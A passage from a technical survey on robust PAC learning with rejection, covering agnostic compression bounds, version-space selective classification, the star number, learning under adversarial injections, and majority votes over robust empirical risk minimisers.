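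The risk bound needs a different calculation, because the rebuilt classifier may now fail some of its tests. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the error rate on m − k test examples is more than t below the risk. This probability is at most e^(−2(m−k)t²). Adding it up over the m^k possible picks, as in the realisable proof, gives

risk ≤ training error + √((k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (2(m − k))).

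Montasser and colleagues credit such bounds to Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor (2005) and note that the bounds also hold for the robust loss. Strictly, the training error here is the error rate on the examples the scheme did not keep, but this hardly matters when k is small compared with m.

With k = 20, m = 100,000 and a training error of 5%, the risk bound is about 8.4%, of which the square-root term contributes 3.4 percentage points. With zero training error, the realisable bound would be 0.23%. The gap between the sample sizes the two bounds require widens as the target becomes stricter. Reducing the square-root term to one percentage point requires about 1.4 million examples, whereas a realisable bound of 1% requires about 20,000.

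The training error of the lowest-risk classifier in H may by chance exceed its risk, but Hoeffding's inequality limits this excess to about 0.4 percentage points here. With probability at least 95%, the rebuilt classifier's risk is therefore within about 3.9 percentage points of the lowest risk in H.

On the line, the agnostic scheme still keeps only one example. After we remove the examples on which the best pair of cut points errs, the smallest remaining positive is more than r above the largest remaining negative. This gap is enough for the scheme to avoid robust errors on the remaining examples. With m = 100,000 and a training error of 5%, the risk bound is 5.9%.

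### The published agnostic result

Palumbo and colleagues take a more general route from the realisable to the agnostic setting. Let M be the number of examples that a realisable learner needs to achieve risk at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Their Lemma A.5 says that agnostic learning then needs at most

O((M/ε²) log²(M/ε) + (1/ε²) log(1/δ))

examples. Since M is at most of order v v* log(v v*), their Theorem A.6 gives an agnostic sample size of

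2^(O((d_c + d_r) log(d_c + d_r))) · (1/ε²) log²(1/ε) + O((1/ε²) log(1/δ)).

The main change from the realisable theorem is that 1/ε² replaces 1/ε. The bound v ≤ 6.1(d_c + d_r) removes the logarithm from the exponent here too.

The paper cites Montasser and colleagues for the proof of the lemma and states that only the loss changes. That proof runs boosting on whole examples until more than half of the voters have no robust error on each remaining example. The majority is then always right if there are two labels and no rejection, but when voters can reject, the most frequent answer may still be wrong. The proof therefore needs the stricter voting rule, which requires more than half of all votes for a label.

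The general reduction works with any realisable learner, but it can make the compressed set very large. Suppose a realisable scheme keeps 20 examples. By the compression bound, it needs about 380 examples to reach risk 1/3 with probability 2/3. The reduction then runs 1 + 48 ln m rounds of boosting, or about 554 for m = 100,000, and keeps 380 examples for each round. The total is about 210,000 examples, more than the whole sample. Applying the realisable scheme directly to the remaining examples keeps only 20.

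This shortcut is available for selective classifiers because their realisable scheme has a fixed size of order v v*. Cai and colleagues use it for the ordinary loss to obtain an agnostic scheme of the same size as their realisable one. For the robust loss with rejection, it gives a sample size of order

(v v*/ε²) log(v v*/ε) + (1/ε²) log(1/δ),

which has two fewer logarithmic factors than Theorem A.6.

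A better analysis of compression probably couldn't remove the remaining logarithm. *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (2018) proves a lower bound on how far training error and risk can differ in the worst case, and it matches the known upper bounds for agnostic compression, including their factor of log(m/k). An argument that uses only a scheme's size therefore can't avoid this factor.

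The method of setting examples aside requires a loss that is either 0 or 1. Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, study predictors that output numbers. The method works if an error counts only when the prediction is off by more than a fixed amount. The sample size again depends on the product of a dimension and its dual, and it grows with 1/ε in the realisable setting and 1/ε² in the agnostic one. If the loss is the size of the error, a predictor can make a small error on every example, so there may be no large part of the sample with zero loss. They therefore developed a different scheme for that case.

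### Between the two rates

The realisable bound shrinks roughly like 1/m and the agnostic one like 1/√m. A single training error seems too small a reason to switch from the first rate to the second. The slower rate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have. A classifier that errs on 1% of inputs has a loss with much smaller variance, so its error rate on a test sample fluctuates less.

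Bounds of the empirical Bernstein type use the variance observed in the sample. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, Chernoff's inequality gives a bound of the same form with simple constants. Let p be the training error and A = (k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k), which is the realisable bound. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ p + √(2pA) + 2A.

When p is zero, the square root vanishes and the bound is 2A, twice the realisable bound. When p is much larger than A, the square root dominates and the bound shrinks like 1/√m again. The rate changes gradually around p = A. The table compares the two agnostic bounds for k = 20, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, where A is 0.23%.

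| Training error | Hoeffding bound | Variance-sensitive bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 23.4% | 23.5% |

The variance-sensitive bound has the largest advantage when the classifier makes few training errors. With a training error of 5%, bringing the risk bound down to 6% requires about 350,000 examples instead of 1.4 million. At a training error of 20%, the advantage has disappeared because the variance-sensitive bound has slightly worse constants.

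## Can a compressed set guarantee that accepted answers are never wrong?

The classifiers built so far may accept wrong answers on a small share of inputs, and under attack those may be the only answers a user sees. A more cautious rule never accepts a wrong answer if the class H meets a condition on perturbed inputs. This rule can still reject clean inputs, but compression limits how often that happens.

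### Answering only where all candidates agree

The version space is the set of classifiers in H that label every training example correctly. Here, the classifiers in H always give a label, and only the rule that combines them can reject. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a rule that labels a point when all classifiers in the version space agree on its label and rejects it otherwise.

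Suppose some classifier h* in H labels every clean input correctly. Then h* fits the training sample, so it belongs to the version space. Wherever the version space is unanimous, the rule gives the same answer as h*, which is correct. This guarantee holds for every sample, without a failure probability δ.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no rule with this guarantee accepts more inputs. If two members of the version space disagree about an input, either could be h*, so any answer there might be wrong.

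The learner can check for disagreement without listing the version space. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the training sample, once with the label + and once with −, and check whether a hyperplane can separate each enlarged sample. If both are separable, classifiers in the version space disagree on the input, so the learner rejects it.

### From clean inputs to perturbed ones

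El-Yaniv and Wiener consider only clean inputs, but their argument extends to perturbed ones by a short inference that is not in their paper. Suppose h* is correct on all of U(x) for almost every x. If the version space is unanimous at a point z in U(x), its answer is h*(z), which is y, so no perturbation can produce an accepted wrong answer. The robust loss with rejection is then 1 only if the rule rejects the clean input, so the risk is the probability of the disagreement region, where at least two members of the version space give different labels.

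For thresholds on the line, this assumption requires a gap above 2r between the classes. A weaker assumption is enough, namely that for each z in U(x), some classifier in H labels all clean inputs correctly and also answers y at z. The classifier can be different for each z. All of these classifiers are in the version space, so a unanimous answer at z cannot differ from y. On the line, if p − n > r, a threshold at p is correct on every shifted negative and a threshold just above n is correct on every shifted positive. The rule therefore needs no larger gap than the pairs of cut points did.

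The rule never uses the perturbation map U, so nobody has to search U(x) for wrong answers. But the guarantee depends on an assumption that we cannot confirm from the sample. If the adversary can move a negative input past the smallest positive training example, the rule accepts the moved input as positive.

This rule has zero risk after one training example on the class where every proper learner fails. The example eliminates every group of classifiers except the one whose points occur, because the others answer − at that example. The remaining classifiers all answer + at their group's clean points and disagree only at isolated perturbed points, which the rule rejects.

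### How often the rule rejects clean inputs

Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, define the version space compression set as the smallest subset of the sample, of size n̂, that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. The reconstruction map can form the version space from this subset and apply the rule. Every member of the version space labels every training example correctly, so the rule accepts all m training inputs and has zero loss on the sample. The compression bound therefore applies with k = n̂.

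However, n̂ depends on the sample, while the simple form of the bound needs a k fixed in advance. Wiener and colleagues therefore apply the bound to every possible size n, allowing a failure probability of δ/(n + 2)² for each. These probabilities add up to less than δ. After simplification, their result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr[disagreement region] ≤ (10 n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / m.

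Like El-Yaniv and Wiener, they state this for clean inputs. Under either assumption about perturbed inputs, the same quantity is the risk under the robust loss with rejection.

For thresholds on the line, the compression map keeps the largest negative and the smallest positive example. The rebuilt classifier answers − at or below the negative example, answers + at or above the positive one, and rejects between them. Since n̂ is at most 2, we can fix k = 2 beforehand and use the bound for unordered sets. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the classifier rejects at most 1.6% of clean inputs.

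The scheme is also stable if the compression map breaks ties in a fixed order. Deleting an example outside the compression set leaves the version space unchanged, so the map still selects the same smallest subset that determines it. The sharper bounds for stable schemes therefore apply, and *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) applies them to the disagreement region. The table shows how much the choice of bound matters for thresholds.

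| Bound for thresholds, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 | Clean inputs rejected, at most |
|---|---|
| Simplified result of Wiener and colleagues | 16% |
| Their bound before simplification | 2.0% |
| Two unordered examples, k fixed | 1.6% |
| Stable, block argument of Bousquet and colleagues | 1.2% |
| Stable, bound that Paccagnan and Tirlea prove tight | 0.88% |
| Direct calculation for the line | 0.47% |

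The scheme that keeps only the smallest positive example has a bound of 1.0% without stability, lower than 1.6%. But the adversary can make the classifier accept a wrong answer on every positive below that example. The version-space rule either rejects such a positive or labels it correctly.

Finding the smallest subset may be hard, but any subset that determines the version space also gives a valid bound. CAL, an active-learning algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, finds such a subset in a single pass. It keeps an example only if the classifiers that fit the earlier examples disagree about its label. For thresholds and continuously distributed inputs, it keeps about 14 of 1,000 examples on average. Wiener and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number kept exceeds the largest n̂ reached during the pass by no more than logarithmic factors.

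### Accepting perturbed inputs as well

The plain rule may accept a clean training input and reject a point right next to it, which Chen and colleagues object to. If h* is correct on all of U(x) for almost every x, the learner can improve on this rule by also discarding every classifier that makes a robust error on a training example. This stricter test does not discard h*, so any answer the remaining classifiers all agree on is still correct.

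Every remaining classifier is correct on all of U(x) for each training input x, so the rule accepts all perturbations of the training inputs and has zero ordinary robust loss on the sample. The compression bound then also limits how often the adversary can force a rejection, though this too is an inference from the published argument. The size k is the number of training examples needed to determine the smaller version space.

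Two examples are again enough on the line. The rule answers − up to a distance r above the largest negative example, and + from a distance r below the smallest positive one. The 1.6% bound then covers both forced and clean rejections. This requires the gap between the classes to exceed 2r and the learner to be able to check classifiers on whole perturbation sets.

### When the rule rejects almost everything

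Interval classifiers answer + inside an interval and − outside it. If all m training inputs are distinct and negative, any new input lies in some very short interval that avoids every training input, while another interval avoids the new input as well. Classifiers in the version space therefore disagree about all new inputs, and the rule rejects every one of those inputs. No training example is redundant, because removing one would let an interval contain that point, so n̂ = m although the class has VC dimension 2.

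But once the sample contains a positive example, the version space depends on at most four examples: the two outermost positives and the nearest negative on either side. For m = 1,000, the bound on the share of clean inputs rejected is about 2.8%, the same as for the rectangles. A sample of this size almost certainly contains a positive if positives make up 1% of the data, but has about a 37% chance of containing none if they make up 0.1%. Without a positive, the rule rejects every input outside the sample.

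*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) typically removes at least a logarithmic factor from the bound on the rejection rate, but it replaces n̂ with the largest value that n̂ takes as the sample grows. For intervals, that value can be large if the first positive example comes late, even when n̂ is four for the full sample.

Linear classifiers have the same problem in two or more dimensions. If all training inputs are negative and lie on a circle, a line can separate any single point on the circle from all the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for some distributions, every learner that guarantees zero error has to reject everything. But when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians in d dimensions, they show that n̂ is at most of order (log m)^d/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so the rejection rate tends to zero.

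### The star number

The star number of a class is an upper bound on n̂ for every sample. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define it as the largest s for which there are s points and classifiers h₀, h₁, …, h_s in the class such that each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 differs from h₀ at the ith point and at none of the others. If there is no largest s, the star number is infinite.

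The value of n̂ cannot exceed s. Let h₀ be a classifier that fits the sample, and let S be a smallest subset of the sample that determines the version space. Removing any example from S enlarges the version space, so some classifier is wrong on that example and correct on the rest of S. These classifiers and h₀ satisfy the definition, so S has at most s members. The two values are equal when the sample consists of the s points in the definition, labeled by h₀, because all of them are then needed.

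The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals, axis-aligned rectangles and linear classifiers in at least two dimensions. Hanneke and Yang also show that intervals of width at least w inside [0, 1] have a star number between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. With w = 0.1 it is at most 22, so for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the rule rejects at most 1.6% of clean inputs under any distribution.

The star number is at least the VC dimension but is not bounded by it. The class of singletons, functions that output 1 at exactly one natural number, has VC dimension 1 but an infinite star number. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) uses this class as an example in which a learner that outputs an arbitrary member of the version space has an expected error of order ln(m)/m. A finite version of the class shows how much a rule may have to reject to guarantee that its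 accepted answers are correct. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, all negative, and H contains the classifier that always answers − and the 1,000 classifiers that answer + at exactly one input. After 1,000 draws, any classifier in H that fits the sample errs on at most one input, or 0.1% of the data. The version-space rule rejects every input it has not seen, about 37% of the data on average.

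For any finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound the rejection rate by a quantity of order (|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, where |H| is the number of classifiers. They prove that the dependence on |H| is unavoidable for some classes. The ordinary risk bound for RERM has ln |H| in place of |H|.

### Reliable answers under larger attacks

So far, we have assumed that some classifier in H is correct at each perturbed point, which limits how far the adversary can move inputs. We can drop this assumption if h* is correct on clean inputs and we know the adversary's reach r. If all classifiers in the version space give the same label at every point from which the adversary could have reached an input z, that label must be the original one, because the original input is one of these points.

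Each answer can then be given a distance within which it is reliable. For thresholds on the line, a negative answer at z is reliable up to the distance from z to the largest negative training example. Balcan, Hanneke, Pukdee and Sharma (2023) study reliability regions under attacks at test time. But a rule that requires reliability at distance r also rejects clean inputs within r of the boundary, and more training data does not remove those rejections.

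In PQ learning, the setting of Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020), test inputs need not resemble the training data. As Edelman and Goel (2026) describe it in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, the learner receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled test inputs from another, which may be adversarial. It must make few errors on the inputs it accepts and reject few inputs from the training distribution.

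For a class of VC dimension d, both rates can be of order √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. The procedure starts with any h in the version space and looks for another member that disagrees with h on accepted inputs making up at least a share ε of all test inputs. If there is one, the procedure rejects every point where the two disagree, and repeats the search. Each round rejects at least a further share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. At the end, the accepted inputs on which h disagrees with the true classifier h* make up less than a share ε of all test inputs, because otherwise the search would have continued.

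All members of the version space agree on the training inputs, so the rejected region contains none of them. At most 1/ε + 1 classifiers from H determine this region, so uniform convergence limits its probability under the training distribution to order d/(εm), up to logarithmic factors. Setting this bound equal to ε gives ε = √(d/m). For d = 10 and m = 10,000, this is about 3.2%, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 0.1% for the usual rate of d/m.

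This procedure works for intervals even if all training inputs are negative. It rejects an interval between training inputs only if many test inputs fall inside it. With ordinary test data, few intervals contain that many, so it accepts most inputs. However, it limits the share of wrong answers but doesn't rule them out, and it needs the test inputs in advance.

### Inputs injected into a sequence

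An adversary may also interfere with the data the learner learns from. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty (2023) study learning over T rounds. In each round, the learner receives either a fresh draw from D or an input chosen by the adversary. It answers or rejects, then sees the correct label, which always comes from the same classifier in H. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but a rejection counts only if the input was drawn from D. The learner never finds out which inputs were drawn from D.

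The version-space rule gives no wrong answers here either, because correctly labelled injections cannot remove h* from the version space. Injections can only shrink the disagreement region. Among the first j genuine draws, only those in their version space compression set can lie in the disagreement region left by the others. By symmetry, the jth draw is in that set with probability at most s/j, where s is the star number. The expected number of genuine inputs that the rule rejects is therefore at most s(1 + ln T). For thresholds with T = 10,000, this bound is about 20.

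If the star number is infinite, this argument gives no limit, and a learner may have to risk some wrong answers. The table lists the published results for both kinds of error combined. The last column sets all constants to one and omits logarithmic factors, except in the first row, where the logarithm is the main term.

| Result | Distribution D | Class | Order of error | T = 10,000, d = 1 where d appears |
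|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | VC dimension d | d² ln T | 9 |
| Goel and colleagues | unknown | VC dimension 1, rectangles | √(dT) | 100 |
| Edelman and Goel, lower bound | unknown | one class of VC dimension 1 | √T | 100 |
| Edelman and Goel | unknown | halfspaces in the plane | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | VC dimension d, injections fixed in advance | d² T^(3/4) | 1,000 |

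Edelman and Goel's lower bound shows that knowing D can matter. Each classifier in their class answers + on one path through a tree and − elsewhere. With T = 10,000, the adversary divides the rounds into about 100 blocks. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the true path, and about one child in 100 is positive. Only one block, chosen at random, contains genuine draws, and the learner cannot tell which. Each time it rejects, there is about a 1% chance that it has rejected a genuine draw, and each time it answers − before seeing the positive child, the chance of a mistake is also of order 1%. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of errors is therefore of order 100.

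Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned when D is unknown, if the adversary fixes its injections in advance. For any α between 0 and 1/3, their method makes on the order of T^(3α) wrong answers and d² T^(1−α) wrongful rejections, up to logarithmic factors, so lowering α reduces the bound on wrong answers but raises the bound on wrongful rejections. The two powers of T are equal at α = 1/4. They also prove that, for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner faces an adversary that causes at least T^α/32 wrong answers or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful rejections on average.

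For linear classifiers and some other structured classes, the method also works against an adversary that adapts to the learner's answers. Whether this is possible for every class of finite VC dimension remains open.

All these guarantees rely on correct labels. A single wrong label can remove h* from the version space, after which a unanimous answer may be wrong. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the arguments of Goel and colleagues and extends the approach to thresholds with randomly flipped labels. With such labels, the learner cannot discard a classifier for disagreeing with a single one, so it has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to discard it.

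## Is compression the best route to a risk bound?

The compression scheme for selective classifiers keeps on the order of v v* examples, which can be exponential in v. Some learnable classes have no scheme of bounded size. In August and September 2026, two papers on robust learning without rejection obtained far smaller sample sizes by directly bounding the risk of a vote over many RERMs. The argument extends to classifiers that reject.

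### A learnable class with no bounded scheme

*Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* describes a robustly learnable class for which every robust compression scheme must grow with the sample. The example starts from partial classifiers, which are undefined at some inputs. A sample is realisable for a class of partial classifiers if some member is defined at every input in the sample and labels each one correctly. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran had already constructed a class of partial classifiers with VC dimension 1 and no compression scheme of bounded size.

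This becomes an example about adversaries if each input x has a twin x′ and the adversary can swap the two. For each partial classifier, we define a new classifier that gives both twins the partial classifier's label on x wherever that label is defined. Where it is undefined, the new classifier labels x as 0 and x′ as 1, so the adversary can always produce a wrong label. A sample of original inputs is therefore robustly realisable for the new class exactly when it is realisable for the partial class. The new class has no bounded robust compression scheme, because such a scheme would also be a bounded scheme for the partial class, which has none.

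The new class is still learnable. For any n + 1 examples, we can list all the ways that members of the class can label them without a robust error, and join two labellings by an edge if they differ on a single example. A learner that sees all labels but one may be unable to tell which end of an edge is the true labelling. In this class the edges form no cycles, so we can direct them so that at most one edge leaves each labelling. A learner that predicts the labelling the edge points to is then wrong on at most one of the n + 1 examples when each is hidden in turn, so its average risk after n examples is at most 1/(n + 1).

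This does not contradict the scheme of size v v* by Montasser and colleagues, which requires the VC dimension v to be finite. The new class must have infinite VC dimension, because otherwise their scheme would be a bounded robust scheme for it.

With rejection, the same obstacle appears even without an adversary. If we treat "undefined" as rejection (⊥) and let U(x) contain only x, the robust loss with rejection is 1 exactly when the classifier rejects or mislabels x. The partial class then becomes a learnable class of selective classifiers with no bounded compression scheme.

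This matters little in practice, because a risk bound needs a limit on k only at the sample size in hand. After three examples, the learner that follows the arrows has an average risk of at most 1/4, whatever weights we put on the sample. The minimax theorem then implies that we can draw groups of three examples at random so that the resulting classifier errs on each training example with probability at most 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality shows that a vote over slightly more than 8 ln m such classifiers can be correct on the whole sample. With m = 100,000, the vote uses 93 classifiers and 279 examples, which gives a risk bound of 3.2%.

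### From ordinary schemes to robust ones

If each perturbation set has at most u elements, an ordinary scheme yields a robust one that is larger by a factor of order log u. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* also proves that this factor disappears if the ordinary scheme is stable.

The proof applies the ordinary scheme to the enlarged sample, which contains every perturbation of every training example. The ordinary scheme selects some of these perturbed points, and the robust scheme keeps the training examples they came from. The reconstruction map generates all perturbations of the kept examples and runs the ordinary compression map on them. This smaller set contains all the selected points, so by stability the compression map selects the same points again, and the robust scheme doesn't need to record which perturbations they were.

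For linear classifiers in ten dimensions, the support vector machine is a stable scheme that keeps at most 11 points. The robust scheme therefore keeps at most 11 examples for any finite u. It is also stable, so the block argument gives a risk bound of 0.37% when m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

The result needs finite perturbation sets because an ordinary scheme only has to work on finite samples. Infinite samples can be harder to compress, as thresholds on the real line show. Suppose the sample contains every rational number. Any two irrational thresholds label some rational number differently, so each threshold needs its own compressed set. But there are uncountably many irrational thresholds and only countably many finite sets of labelled rational numbers, so no scheme can compress all of these samples to finite sets. The paper leaves open whether every ordinary scheme has a robust counterpart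 of the same order, without the factor log u.

### Voting over many robust classifiers

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learner on many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Montasser applies it to RERM. For each voter, his procedure picks a random t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them.

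Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently developed a variant that keeps each training example with probability 1/2. Their exact version runs RERM on every subset of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

In the realisable setting without rejection, both methods achieve risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ from a number of examples of order

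(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the VC dimension of the class. The earlier bound of Montasser and colleagues was of order d d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and the dual VC dimension d* can be exponential in d. No bound for all perturbation maps can improve on the new rate by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning, where U(x) contains only x, already requires that many examples.

As in the earlier class with 100 training examples, a vote can succeed where a single RERM fails because the voters may err at different points. Montasser describes this as changing the order of two operations. For a single RERM, we measure how often the adversary can find a point where that classifier is wrong, and this rate may stay above a positive constant however large the sample is. For the vote, the adversary must choose one perturbed point for all the RERMs, and we measure the share of them that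 are wrong there. The largest such share, averaged over fresh examples, is at most of order d/m, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why at most 60d examples go wrong

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their bound by counting subsets. They start with a robustly realisable sample of m examples. They remove each example in turn, take the vote over all subsets of the remaining m − 1, and check whether the adversary can perturb the removed example so that the vote is wrong. Let q be the number of examples for which it can, and for each of these let zᵢ be a perturbed point at which the vote is wrong.

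Half of all 2^m subsets omit example i. At least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at zᵢ, since otherwise the vote would be right. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Averaged over all subsets, the classifiers are therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q points. At least 1/16 of the subsets must then produce classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of the points, because with any smaller share the average would fall below a quarter.

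By Sauer's lemma, classifiers in the class produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on the q points when q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.

But a classifier trained on example i has no robust error on it, so it is right at zᵢ. Every subset that produces this pattern must omit all the examples where the pattern has an error. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit that many specified examples. Combining the two counts gives

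2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d,

which is false once q reaches 60d.

For instance, suppose d = 1 and q = 60. There are at most 61 patterns, so at least 1 in 976 subsets produce the same pattern with at least 12 errors. All those subsets omit the same 12 examples, but only 1 in 4,096 subsets does that.

The count holds for every realisable sample, however it was drawn. Because the m examples are independent draws, the average risk of a vote trained on m − 1 of them is at most 60d/m.

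### From the average to a single sample

A classifier's risk can be low on average over training samples but high for some of them. To keep it low with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a classifier on the first t examples for each t from m/4 to m − 1, then take a majority vote over these classifiers.

We test each vote on the next example in the sequence, which the vote has not seen, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the vote's risk. We can also analyze the test in reverse. If we know which t + 1 examples came first but not their order, each is equally likely to have been the last of them, so the count limits the probability of an error to 60d/(t + 1). Concentration inequalities applied in both directions show that, with high probability, the average risk of the votes is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

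If the final majority vote makes a robust error on an example, at least half of the voting classifiers err on that example. The majority vote's risk is therefore at most twice the average risk of the voting classifiers.

### The same count with rejection

The argument for rejection follows the same steps, with triples in place of perturbed points. This is an inference from Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof, which is about classifiers that always give a label. The vote outputs a label only if more than half of the voters give it.

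This rule makes no robust error on an example if fewer than half of the voters err on each of the example's triples. So if the vote trained without example i has a robust error on (xᵢ, yᵢ), at least half of its voters err on a single triple (xᵢ, z, yᵢ), which replaces zᵢ in the count. The functions in T(H) produce at most (eq/v)^v error patterns on q triples, and a classifier trained on example i errs on none of that example's triples. The count uses no other facts about the class or the loss, so there are at most 60v examples on which the vote trained without that example has a robust error.

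If the vote instead output the most frequent answer, as few as a third of the voters might err on the triple. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a version of the count for any fixed share of erring voters, so the number would still be proportional to v, with a larger constant.

The step to a high-probability bound also still works. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a learner that ignores the order of its examples, and both conditions hold if RERM follows a fixed rule that ignores order. The final majority vote again outputs a label only if more than half of the classifiers vote for it. If the majority vote has a robust error on an example, at least half of the classifiers err on one of that example's triples, so its risk is at most twice their average risk. As in the original proof, the relevant losses must be measurable.

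In the realisable setting, learning with rejection therefore needs on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Since v is at most 6.1(d_c + d_r), this number grows at most linearly in d_c + d_r, whereas the published bound grows exponentially.

In general, the bound must depend on both dimensions. For some classes, even ordinary learning requires a number of examples proportional to d_c. For d_r, suppose there are 100 positive inputs, each paired with a negative input that the adversary can turn into it. The class has one labelling function, which is right on all clean inputs, and its rejecting functions can reject any subset of the positives. A fair coin decides which one of the two inputs in each pair occurs. The classifier must answer + at the positive input if that input occurs, but must not answer + there if the negative occurs. After 50 draws, about 60 pairs are still unseen, and any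 learner is wrong on half of them on average, so its average risk is about 30%.

The constants are large but usable. With the constants worked out, the concentration inequality that Hanneke and Shaeiri use gives a risk bound of about (500v + 16 ln(2/δ))/m. For v = 5 and δ = 0.05, a bound of 10% requires about 26,000 examples. The compression scheme required about five billion, with v* = 64 and its constants included.

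### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting without rejection, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the risk exceeds the lowest risk R* in the class by at most a constant multiple of

√(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

This gives a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². When R* is zero, the square-root term is zero and the bound has the faster realisable rate. With the constant set to one, d = 10, m = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and R* = 5%, the excess is about 0.27 percentage points.

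Their agnostic learner chooses the threshold of the vote from the data instead of fixing it at one half. It uses the first two thirds of the sample to compute, for each input, an average share of voters that output 1, and the last third to choose the share above which the final classifier outputs 1. To show that a good threshold exists, they average the risk over many thresholds.

That step is weaker with rejection because a threshold can fail on an example in two ways. The vote rejects the clean input if the threshold is too high and accepts a wrong label if it is too low. The averaging argument then bounds the risk by roughly twice R* instead of R*.

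Montasser takes another route, which uses compression. He applies the general reduction from the agnostic to the realisable setting, with bagging as the realisable learner. The excess risk is of order √((d ln² m + ln(1/δ))/m). The same reduction works for selective classifiers, with v in place of d, if both layers of voting require more than half of the votes.

### The number of RERM runs

The exact vote and the older construction are both impractical because they run RERM on an enormous number of subsamples. Random sampling greatly reduces the number of runs bagging needs. Montasser's method needs on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) runs in total, while Hanneke and Shaeiri's needs on the order of d* + ln(m/δ) runs for each of its roughly 3m/4 votes. All these runs can be done in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before.

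A sampled vote may differ from the exact one where the exact vote is close. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore count the examples on which at least a quarter of the classifiers, rather than half, are wrong at some perturbed point, and this count is still proportional to d. The dual VC dimension limits how many voters must be sampled to estimate the share of wrong classifiers to within a quarter at all points at once. With that many voters, the sampled vote is right on the remaining examples.

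The table compares the methods without rejection. The values in the last column assume that all constants are one, m = 10,000, δ = 0.05, d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the largest value possible for this d.

| Method | Sample size, without logarithms | Order of RERM runs | Runs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression with boosting, 2019 | d d*/ε | m^d | 10⁴⁰ |
| Vote over all subsets | d/ε | 2^m | 10³⁰¹⁰ |
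| Vote over sampled subsets | d/ε | m(d* + ln(m/δ)) | 15 million |
| Vote over bootstrap samples | d/ε | d* + ln(1/δ) | 2,050 |

With rejection, v and v* replace d and d* because a sampled vote must estimate, for every triple, the share of voters that err on it. The dual dimension therefore no longer affects the number of examples, only the number of RERM runs.

Montasser proves that learners of this kind need at least d* calls to RERM in the worst case. For every d, there is a collection of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can fail, however many training examples it has. For some class in the collection and some realisable distribution, its risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls, whereas a vote over three classifiers is enough for optimal ordinary learning. The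 lower bound also covers selective classifiers, because a class may contain only classifiers that never reject.

The dual dimension is modest for many classes besides halfspaces. For feed-forward networks with threshold activations, it is polynomial in d. The greater problem is then the computation needed for a single RERM run. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, and if it leaves a robust error on a training example, the central step of the count fails for that example.

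### Near-quadratic compression

Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme stores a separate subsample for each voter, and the number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension. The scheme that Cai and colleagues published in November 2026 uses a single set of examples to specify all the voters. It keeps on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d additional bits. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a number of examples proportional to d is enough, but this remains open.

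The scheme fixes an order on the class before sampling. A set W of training inputs divides the class into cells, with two classifiers in the same cell if they agree on every input in W. The first classifier in each cell joins a pool of voters. The reconstruction map can compute this pool from W without labels, and by Sauer's lemma the pool has at most (|W| + 1)^d members.

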